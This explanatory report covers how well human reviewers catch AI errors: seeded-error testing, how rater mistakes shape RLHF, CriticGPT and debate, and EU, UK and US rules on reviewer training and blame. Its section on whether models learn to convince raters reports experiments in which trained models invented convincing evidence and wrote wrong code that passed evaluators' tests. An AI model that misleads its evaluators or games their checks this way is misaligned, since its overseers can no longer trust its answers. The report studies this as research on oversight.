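If the clerks catch 60 of 100 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is 0.60 ± 0.096, or roughly 50% to 70%. That is precise enough to show that clerks are missing a lot, but not to detect a modest improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% after a change to the screen, the office would need about 350 seeded errors before the change and 350 after it. The estimate is also for the clerks as a group. If ten clerks each saw ten seeded errors, a clerk who caught six could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 85%.

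An office that handles 1,000 claims a month and adds 20 seeded errors to them would need five months to collect 100 results. It could add all 100 in one month, but then nearly 14% of the recommendations in the queue would be wrong instead of 5%. Clerks who noticed would become more suspicious, so the measured catch rate would be higher than in ordinary months. An office could keep the seeding rate high for good, as airports in effect do, but it would have to accept the extra false alarms.

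The seeded errors also need to resemble the real ones. The crowdworkers who checked emissions figures were far better at spotting typos than errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules. If the office planted only misspelt names and swapped digits, it would get a flattering result that didn't measure how well reviewers catch errors about holiday pay. As 30 of its 50 real errors involve one-off payments, about 60 of every 100 seeded errors should too. The office can't seed kinds of error that nobody has discovered yet, so it still needs an expert to examine a random sample of approved claims.

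Seeded errors don't measure false alarms. To measure those, an expert has to re-examine the claims where the clerk changed a recommendation the AI actually made, 125 a month in the earlier example. This is worth doing because a manager who rewards clerks only for catching seeded errors gives them a reason to reject anything that looks slightly odd.

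## What happens when briefly trained reviewers' judgements train the AI?

When the benefits clerk approves a wrongful refusal, one claimant loses money. The office might also send its clerks' decisions to the supplier, which could use them to train the next version of the system. That version would then learn to refuse people with holiday pay, because the clerks' approvals would label those refusals as correct.

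A rater is a reviewer whose judgements developers use to train or evaluate an AI model. Companies that build chatbots rely on thousands of raters, mostly to compare or score the chatbots' answers. Like the clerk, raters may have only a few days' preparation and only minutes for each case.

### From a rater's choice to a model's behaviour

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters first wrote good answers to prompts, and a language model learned to imitate them. Then, for about 33,000 prompts, raters ranked four to nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A second model, called the reward model, learned to predict those rankings. Finally, the language model answered about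 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers in place of the raters, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model gives each answer a score r, and it learns scores that fit the raters' choices:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If raters choose answer A over answer B half the time, the two get equal scores. If they choose A 73% of the time, A scores one point higher. The scores therefore reflect which answers raters prefer, even when those answers are false.

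Suppose a claimant whose last payslip includes holiday pay asks a chatbot whether they qualify for income support. One answer says confidently, and wrongly, that their income is over the limit. The other correctly explains that holiday pay doesn't count, but is longer and more hesitant. Raters who notice the error choose the correct answer. The rest judge by style, and 80% of them choose the confident one. If a share k of raters notice the error, the share who choose the wrong answer is

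p = 0.8 × (1 − k)

The last step of training also penalises the model, with a weight β, for moving too far from its original behaviour. In theory, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by e^(d/β), where d is the wrong answer's score minus the correct one's. The table assumes that β is 0.1 and that the model originally gave the wrong answer one time in five and the correct one otherwise.

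| Raters who notice the error | Raters who choose the wrong answer | Score difference (d) | How often the trained model gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56% | +0.24 | 74% |
| 37.5% | 50% | 0 | 20% |
| 50% | 40% | −0.41 | 0.4% |

A clerk who catches only 30% of errors can still be useful, but in this example, training on the judgements of raters who catch 30% is worse than using no raters, because it makes the error nearly four times as common. Real training doesn't follow the example exactly, because the reward model also draws on what it learned from other prompts, and developers usually stop training before it reaches the theoretical result.

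Random mistakes do less damage than errors that most raters miss. A rater who clicks at random moves p towards 50%, which shrinks the difference in scores but doesn't reverse it. Checking whether raters agree won't reveal the errors that most of them miss because, as the software engineer Spurthi Tallam points out in the Hindustan Times, five people with the same misunderstanding will agree with each other and still be wrong.

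### Who the raters are

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rate answers for InstructGPT. It chose people who did well on a screening test of their sensitivity to different groups' preferences and their ability to spot potentially harmful answers. It then trained them for the project, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

Another group of raters produced no training data and did not take the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did, and agreed with one another slightly more (77% of the time, against 73%). The screening doesn't seem to have made raters agree more, though this doesn't show which group judged better.

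The work has since become an industry. In September 2025 the Guardian published interviews with ten current and former raters of Google's AI products. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing* (Casilli, 2025) reposts the article in full. The raters worked for GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Hitachi. According to the workers, the number of "super raters" at GlobalLogic grew from 25 in 2023 to almost 2,000.

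One of them, the writer Rebecca Jackson-Artis, started after less than a week of training. Managers first told her to put quality before speed, then complained that she was slow. One of her tasks was to enter details about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, a subject she knew little about. Another rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15, and in that time she had to read, check and rate about 500 words. Since December 2024, Google's guidelines have not allowed raters working on its Gemini chatbot to skip prompts outside their expertise. They must rate the parts they understand and note that they lack the knowledge for the rest.

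When two raters disagreed, they met to settle on one rating. One worker said that in practice the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their answer. Such meetings would raise agreement without necessarily making the ratings more accurate.

Google replied that the ratings are one of many things it uses to measure how well its systems work, and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". GlobalLogic declined to comment. If Google is right, raters' mistakes make its measurements of a model less accurate without changing the model itself. But the mistakes could still affect the product if Google uses those measurements to decide which version to release. Ten interviews also can't show what is typical of the workforce, which may include 12,000 people across Google's contractors, according to an estimate in The Nation (2025).

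Some of OpenAI's raters have also reportedly used AI to do the work, according to reports in September 2026. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* summarises an investigation by 404 Media, which found that some projects involve more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the three contractors it interviewed about OpenAI's projects said that people had lost their places for using AI. Mercor, which supplies some of the raters, said that its contracts prohibit this and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. Another contractor, who had worked for several firms, admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

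Raters who consult a chatbot may do more harm than raters who choose at random, because random choices partly cancel out, while raters who ask the same chatbot tend to repeat the same errors.

Selection of reviewers now seems stricter than it was for InstructGPT. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that brokers such as Mercor recruit programmers, lawyers and bankers through AI-run video interviews, and that Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. Preparation may not have improved as much. One communications expert described her introduction to the work as isolating and without human guidance. The client later cut the time for each task and withheld pay from anyone who ran over, which gives experts good reason to accept an answer that merely looks right.

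### Do models learn to convince raters?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this kind of training makes a model's wrong answers harder to spot. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, too little time to read the whole passage. In a programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases.

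The researchers recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, for the reading task, and ten students with programming experience for the programming task. After practising on warm-up examples, all the participants judged answers from models before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which.

| Task, and what the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
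|---|---|---|
| Reading, predicted verdicts of people judging similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models at the tasks. The evaluators tried at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spending slightly longer on programs after the models were trained. But the models' mistakes had changed. The reading model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators devised, even when it was wrong.

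The programming result shows most clearly how a quick check can shape a model. In a pilot, people had tested each program with two or three simple cases, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, and it learned to pass simple tests. When they rewarded models for being correct instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

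#### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could score arguments only on how good they sounded. The model being trained was given only the beginning, which in about 86% to 88% of examples wasn't enough to find the answer, so it could do little except guess and argue well. In their rerun, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

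Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. They attribute the original pattern to the missing text. But when they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, the pattern did not return, even though accuracy stayed close to chance. The newer model or the reasoning step may therefore have removed it.

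The rerun covered only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. In the programming task, about 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short, but the researchers who did the rerun would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of that result.

Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They say popular training software often cuts texts short, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with limited time can't check long documents.

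A leading AI company can give its models the full text, so the experiment probably overstates the danger there. The reply is more persuasive for raters working outside their field. Someone who rates an answer about astrophysics without knowing the subject is in much the same position as a reward model that hasn't seen the passage. The critique doesn't change the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from these particular models, but it makes it unclear how often normal training produces models like them. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on their users' ratings.

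### Labelling with the model's suggestions

Raters' judgements also serve as the answer key for measuring a model's accuracy. To save time, a developer might show raters the model's own answers and ask them to correct them. Seeing those answers draws raters towards them, which biases the key too.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this with 410 crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). In the main experiment, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccines, and chose from 20 labels, such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's suggested labels, either as a list, with or without a note that they came from AI, or already highlighted on the screen.

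GPT-4's suggestions didn't save time. Workers without them averaged 54 seconds per excerpt, while those with them averaged 66 to 79 seconds but also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed simple checks of understanding about as often as the others.

Workers who saw GPT-4's suggested labels chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on the display, compared with 40% for workers who labelled unaided.

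Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against each set of human labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model adds labels the humans didn't use or misses ones they did. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided workers' labels and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions as a list. GPT-4's labels were the same both times, so the score rose only because the workers' labels were different, and GPT-4's suggestions had influenced those labels.

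The assisted labels weren't necessarily worse. The task was subjective, the unaided workers often disagreed, and some suggestions may have drawn attention to things they had overlooked. For example, unaided workers applied "basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, while those who saw GPT-4's list applied it to 19. Either number could be closer to what an expert would say. But the assisted labels can't be used to check whether GPT-4 is right, because they are no longer independent of it. They can also look more reliable than they are. All five workers agreed on 38% of GPT-4's suggested labels when these were already highlighted, compared with 8% when workers had no suggestions.

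### Can AI help raters judge better?

Developers can help raters find errors they would otherwise miss. In the holiday pay example, raising the share of raters who notice the error from 30% to 50% was enough to change training from rewarding the error to nearly eliminating it. Help could therefore be valuable even if raters still missed half the errors.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that quotes parts of another model's answer and explains what is wrong with them. To train it, contractors hid subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then rated several critiques of that code. Because they had planted the bugs, which were much like errors seeded in an office's review queue, they knew whether a critique had found them. Contractors agreed more about critiques when they had a known bug to refer to.

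CriticGPT found substantially more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors did. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more complete critiques than those who worked alone, and included fewer invented problems than CriticGPT alone. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so a large part of their contribution was removing false alarms.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When it claimed to find a problem, people reviewed the answer again with its critique. In 24% of these cases, they said it had found something that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater rated "flawless" answers that low only 6% of the time. CriticGPT had also chosen which answers people reviewed again, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure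 how much critiques help them. But the results suggest that the original raters had let many poor answers through.

Unlike a suggested label, a critique gives the rater reasons to doubt an answer, but it can still mislead. CriticGPT invented bugs much more often than people did, and if a critic overlooks holiday pay, every rater who relies on it may overlook it too. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could introduce consistent new biases of this kind. They didn't test whether assisted ratings produce a better model, because the experiment would have been too expensive.

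The study's contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and took about 50 minutes over each review. A rater with ten minutes and no knowledge of Python would struggle to tell a real bug from an invented one. Newer models are probably better critics than the GPT-4-based one in this study, but a rater still has to decide whether to believe their criticisms.

Debate is meant to help people judge answers they can't check by themselves. Two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them, in the hope that each model will expose the other's false claims. McAleese and colleagues cite research on debates about stories the judges hadn't read, which found that judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, which drew on the same collection of passages, a more persuasive model made people less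 accurate. One likely reason is that nobody argued for the other answer.

The evidence for debate comes mainly from multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories, a setup McAleese and colleagues call a "toy setting". Each question had a correct answer, and a debater could often support it with a quotation. Debate might work for questions about holiday pay, where the rule is written down. It would be harder to use for some of the work OpenAI's contractors do, such as judging whether a reply is too flattering, because there may be no passage for either side to quote.

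## What training does the law require of reviewers?

The EU, the UK and some US authorities have rules that require or encourage organisations to have competent people review AI decisions. Few of these rules specify what a reviewer must know. None of those discussed here sets a minimum number of training hours or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

The EU's AI Act directly requires organisations to use trained reviewers. Data protection law mostly works indirectly, by attaching extra duties to decisions that no person has really made. An organisation that wants to avoid those duties needs a reviewer who is involved enough for the decision to count as a person's.

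### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes the provider, which develops and supplies a system, from the deployer, which uses it. The benefits office in the invented example is a deployer. Its system would probably be high-risk, a category that covers many uses of AI in hiring, education, policing and access to public services. Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems.

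In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, contains four provisions directly relevant to reviewers' training.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Measures to support the AI literacy of staff who operate or use it | Already in force, in a softer form since 27 July 2026 |
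| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | A design that people can oversee effectively, and that enables reviewers to understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 14(5) | Providers and deployers of systems for remote biometric identification | Separate confirmation of each match by at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority | 2 December 2027 |
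| Article 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and the necessary support | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The amendments postponed the high-risk duties, which would have applied from 2 August 2026. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, the 2028 date is for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. The benefits office would have until December 2027. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the difficulty comes from the late arrival of technical standards, which are supposed to set out in detail how providers can comply.

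#### AI literacy

Until July 2026, Article 4 required organisations to do their best to ensure that staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. Now they need only take measures to support its development, without having to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The European Union explains in the recitals that the stricter duty didn't suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

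Lewis Silkin interprets the law to mean that organisations should document their training and awareness programmes but needn't certify anyone's competence. The office's half-day briefing might satisfy this if it also covered how AI systems go wrong. But the measures must take into account what staff already know, where they use the system and whom its decisions affect, so a generic course bought for the whole workforce may not be enough for people who decide claims.

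The softer wording may harm claimants less than it seems to. Tests of short AI courses have found little evidence that they make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so reviewers might not have caught many more wrongful refusals under a stricter duty to provide such courses.

#### Competence, training, authority and support

Article 26(2) matters more to the clerk because it concerns the people who oversee a particular high-risk system. It requires them to have authority and support as well as training and competence. It doesn't define what training or competence is "necessary", however, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The Polish job centres, whose advisers were short of time and training, would have struggled to comply with Article 26(2).

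Providers must supply some of the training material. Their instructions must include the system's accuracy, any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy, and the human oversight measures. If the provider of the benefits system knew that it misread holiday pay, the office should learn this from the instructions and could teach it to the clerk. If the provider didn't know, the office would have to discover the fault by monitoring the system, which the Act also requires.

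The EDPS has published something closer to a syllabus. Its 2025 paper on human oversight recommends that training cover:

- how the system works, including its capabilities and limits;
- examples of wrong recommendations, and how to respond to the most common failures;
- the steps for approving or rejecting an output, and whether the reviewer must explain a rejection;
- the tools for correcting the system or taking back control;
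- the purpose of the review, including which kind of mistake does more harm;
- criteria for a good decision when there is no clear right answer.

The benefits clerk's briefing covered only part of this. It didn't cover the holiday pay problem or whether a wrongful refusal is worse than a wrongful payment. The EDPS also wants the training to suit people with different levels of experience. To support using wrong recommendations in training, it cites the life-support experiment, in which practice reduced one kind of error but not the other.

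The paper offers no legal interpretation, so an office can't assume that following the list satisfies Article 26(2). The list also doesn't specify a length of training or a pass mark.

Reviewers who understand the system may still decide unfairly if they put their employer's wishes first. The EDPS describes field experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to be fair than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A course on discrimination might do little to change this unless managers also made it clear that fairness came first.

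### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but it does not explicitly require anyone to reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and note that the Act names no other.

Their main criticism is that the duty doesn't match the causes of automation bias. Providers control the screen and the instructions, while deployers control workload, time, training and how they hold staff to account, but the duty to enable awareness is explicitly on providers alone. A provider might treat it as a duty to display a notice. The clerk would then know about automation bias but still have fifty claims to get through that day. Reducing the clerk's workload could help more, even without making the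 clerk more aware of the problem. The mixed results of the experiments on warnings give this criticism some support.

Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act can be read more strictly. Article 14 requires systems that people can oversee *effectively*, so a notice that has no effect shouldn't be enough. They also read Article 26(2) together with Article 14, which would make the benefits office responsible for the causes of automation bias within its control. No court can apply this reading until the duties take effect.

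There are good reasons for the Act's caution, several of which Laux and Ruschemeier give themselves. Researchers haven't settled what causes automation bias in high-risk uses of AI or how it interacts with people's tendency to distrust algorithms. A measure that suits a hospital may not suit a benefits office, and a detailed list in the Act could soon be out of date. Providers under pressure to prevent over-reliance might also encourage reviewers to be too suspicious. In an office where 95% of recommendations are right, that could cause more mistakes than it prevents.

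Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may also focus on automation bias because lawmakers cared more about keeping people in control than about the errors people make when they wrongly overrule a machine. That priority is easier to defend when the reviewer overturns a refusal than when the reviewer stops a payment that somebody needs.

The Act also requires providers to include suitable interface tools and to enable reviewers to interpret the output, disregard it or stop the system. The criticism is therefore strongest on working conditions, which Article 26(2) covers only through the vague word "support". Organisations can reasonably be left to choose their own method while the best one is uncertain, but that uncertainty is a weak reason to excuse them from checking whether their method works.

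Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases. They thought the Act itself was unlikely to be amended soon. An amendment followed the next year, but it left the wording of Article 14 unchanged.

Some organisations may escape these duties. Article 6(3) lets a provider decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for example because it isn't meant to influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. The provider's claim that a person will properly review the output could therefore remove the duty to train that person. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a system meant only to support people can still sway them. According to Lewis Silkin, providers must document their assessment and authorities can ask to see it.

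### Two people for a face match

The Act's most specific rule about reviewers requires at least two competent and trained people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. These systems identify people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database. The rule covers searches for a face in a crowd but not one-to-one checks, such as comparing a traveller's face with their passport.

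Suppose both reviewers performed like the untrained volunteers in the face recognition test at its highest security setting, who accepted 21% of false matches and rejected 33% of true ones. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept a false match only about 4% of the time:

0.21 × 0.21 ≈ 0.04

But at least one of them would reject a true match 55% of the time:

1 − (0.67 × 0.67) ≈ 0.55

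The rule would protect innocent people well, but it would also lose more than half of the correct matches. The same lookalikes would often fool both reviewers, so the protection would be weaker in practice.

The meaning of "separately" in practice also matters. The EDPS distinguishes between a second reviewer who checks the first one's decision and two reviewers who decide at the same time without seeing each other's answers. The second arrangement prevents the first answer from influencing the other reviewer and seems closer to the wording of the Act.

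The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception could be large, because police forces and border agencies are among the most obvious users of this technology. The people with the most to lose from a false match may therefore not get the second check.

### When does a reviewer make a decision human?

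The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not require reviewers of AI decisions to take a course. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

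Training matters because a decision may still count as solely automated if the reviewer can't assess it. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require meaningful human involvement, which means that the review must be more than a token gesture and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber in April 2023, after drivers challenged the company's decisions to close their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said its risk team had reviewed the cases, but the court concluded that the team's involvement was little more than symbolic. After this ruling, a company can't rely on simply having a review team, and would be wise to keep evidence of what its reviewers examined and knew.

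In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the practices of SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and a bank used this score when deciding whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that this can be true even when someone at the bank has the formal and practical power to decide otherwise.

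They conclude that an organisation could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. Article 22 could apply if the recommendation still determined the result, even if the benefits clerk had excellent training and understood automation bias. The office might then rely on a law that authorises automated decisions, if that law includes suitable safeguards.

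It is hard to prove how much a recommendation determined the result. A low override rate wouldn't be enough, so a court would need other evidence, such as how long the clerk spent on each claim and whether they opened the payslip.

These rules may change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council are still negotiating separate proposals to amend the GDPR.

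### The UK's test

Under the UK GDPR, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The amended rules, which are in force, don't specify any training for the person involved.

The test in ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) has three conditions: a system is making a decision about a person, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and the decision is solely automated. If all three are met, the organisation must put safeguards in place. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling*, these include telling people about the decision, letting them comment on it and contest it, and providing human intervention.

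The ICO warns organisations to consider the questions together, because if they identify the wrong decision, they may look for human involvement at the wrong point. One of its examples is a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by urgency. A doctor may later examine every patient, but the system has already decided who waits. Employers can make the same mistake when managers interview the candidates a tool shortlisted but nobody properly reviews the rest.

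The ICO published this version of the guidance as a draft on 31 March 2026 and still labels it a draft on its page. Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026) reports that the ICO planned to use the responses it received by 29 May to prepare the final text. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026) reports that a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions was also expected later in the year, and that regulations requiring the ICO to prepare it were due to take effect on 12 May.

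The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, so more detail would be useful. The code could fill much of the gap in the legislation by specifying what reviewers must know and how organisations should check that they know it.

The ICO says that UK organisations can make solely automated decisions in a wide range of circumstances if they provide the safeguards. A company whose reviewers hardly look at the files could therefore stop claiming that the reviewers decide, tell people that a system does, and use the staff time to review contested cases properly. But people who don't know how to contest a decision would get no human check.

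### Rules in the United States

The US has no general federal law on reviewers of AI decisions, so requirements depend on who makes the decision, where and about what.

California's privacy regulations contain one of the clearest definitions of human involvement. They apply to businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and health care. A person's involvement counts only if that person:

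- knows how to interpret and use the system's output;
- reviews and analyses the output along with any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Businesses already using such technology must comply with the rules on it by 1 January 2027. The rules don't apply to a business whose reviewers meet all three conditions, because its technology isn't replacing human decision-making. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors signed off refusals in 1.2 seconds each, which would fail the second condition. A reviewer who read the whole file but missed most of the errors could still meet all three.

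Federal agencies have a more direct training duty. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put its minimum practices in place. They must ensure that the people who operate these systems have enough training, assessment and oversight to interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. Training should be periodic and specific to the system.

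This goes further than the EU's duty to support AI literacy because it includes onboarding and some form of assessment. But each agency chooses the assessment, so a quiz about the rules might be enough, even if it didn't test whether staff could spot a wrong recommendation.

Some states rely on professional qualifications instead. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect on 1 July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each refusal of care made on grounds of medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and can't rely solely on recommendations from another source, which would include an AI system. California's SB 1120 has reserved such decisions for licensed clinicians since January 2025.

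A licensed doctor knows far more about medicine than brief training could teach, but may not know a system's weak spots or have enough time to look for them. The doctors who signed Cigna's refusals were also qualified. Arizona's requirement of individual review could prevent batch approvals, but only if regulators check how doctors carry out the reviews.

### Does any of these laws require a measured catch rate?

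The AI Act requires more measurement of the system than of its reviewers. Providers must declare the system's accuracy, and deployers must keep its logs for at least six months. Before first using the system, public bodies must also assess its impact on fundamental rights, describe how they will carry out human oversight, and notify the authorities of the results. A benefits office could describe its oversight in full without knowing whether its clerk catches any mistakes.

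If the provider's declared error rate holds for the office's own claims, that rate and the office's override rate together set an upper limit on the share of errors that reviewers catch. A low limit could reveal a bad review, but the two figures would almost never be enough to show that the review worked.

Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of Article 14, that oversight must actually be effective, comes closest to requiring a test. They say testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would impose such a costly measure on all high-risk systems. They expect experts in a lawsuit to look at indirect evidence, such as what reviewers had been told and how quickly they approved decisions. One wrong approval would rarely prove bias, because that usually takes many decisions.

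A universal catch rate would also be hard to define, because some decisions have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose provider considers it fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If ten women and ten men apply and the tool selects three women and four men, it fails this test, because the women's rate is 75% of the men's. A reviewer might still reasonably consider the selection fair, and discrimination law might use a different test, so whether the reviewer missed an error depends on whose definition applies.

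That objection doesn't apply to holiday pay, where the rules determine the answer. A law could require measured catch rates for errors of that kind and use other checks for disputed judgements. One such check is a monthly bias review, which the ICO expects of employers that use automated recruitment tools, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* (2026). These reviews can reveal unequal treatment of different groups, but not errors that affect every group equally.

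The EDPS says standard ways to measure how well human oversight performs are urgently needed. The AI Act's technical standards, many of which are still unfinished, could include such measures without another change to the Act.

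## Who is responsible when a reviewer approves a wrong decision?

A law can require the benefits office to train its clerk without settling who answers for a wrongful refusal that the clerk approves. Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" has at least three meanings:

- **Having the task.** Checking recommendations is the clerk's job, in the way that watching the pool is a lifeguard's.
- **Being legally liable.** The law may make someone pay compensation, correct the decision or face punishment. A refused claimant normally appeals against the office, not the clerk.
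- **Deserving blame.** It may or may not be fair to hold the mistake against someone.

Someone can be responsible for a task without deserving blame when it fails, as when a lifeguard does everything right but cannot save a swimmer. A supplier that knew its system misread holiday pay and kept quiet may deserve blame even if its contract rules out liability. When an office says that "the clerk is responsible for the final decision", it usually means that making the decision is the clerk's job, but after a mistake people may take the statement as a reason to blame the clerk.

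### What could the clerk know and change?

Philosophers since Aristotle have generally set two conditions for blame. The person must have had some control over what they did, and must either have known what they were doing or have been at fault for not finding out.

The clerk's half-day briefing outlined the income rules but didn't mention one-off payments. If it also left out the rule on holiday pay, the clerk could read the whole payslip and still approve the refusal, and it would be hard to blame them. The clerk would be easier to blame if they knew the rule but never opened a payslip that had a line marked "holiday pay". At fifty claims in a working day of seven and a half hours, the clerk has nine minutes for each, enough to open a payslip if they have no other duties.

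The clerk can change a recommendation, but not the AI system, the number of claims or the contents of the briefing. Pressure from a manager can also weaken the clerk's control over the recommendation. A clerk who spots the holiday pay but approves the refusal because the manager dislikes overrides is still to blame, but less so because of that pressure.

The EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight, taken from Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need the means to intervene, relevant information, the agency to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. Means and agency are forms of control, and knowledge requires information. Employers influence reviewers' intentions too, although these seem more up to the reviewer.

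Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income that people on benefits had reported, and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were supposed to review the notices. According to the EDPS, they had the power and understanding to override the system in theory, but many processed notices without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume. Neither ignorance nor lack of control fully excuses them. But the managers who set the targets had more control over the scheme, and in its 2023 report a Royal Commission criticised ministers and senior officials most harshly.

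Blame isn't a fixed quantity, so blaming the managers more doesn't mean blaming the staff less.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person working with an automated system can end up taking the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation in a similar way.

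One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level. A reading from another tank misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming it mainly on human error.

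Another is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control, and one of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The stall warning then misled them. It stopped when the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid, and sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the problem. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

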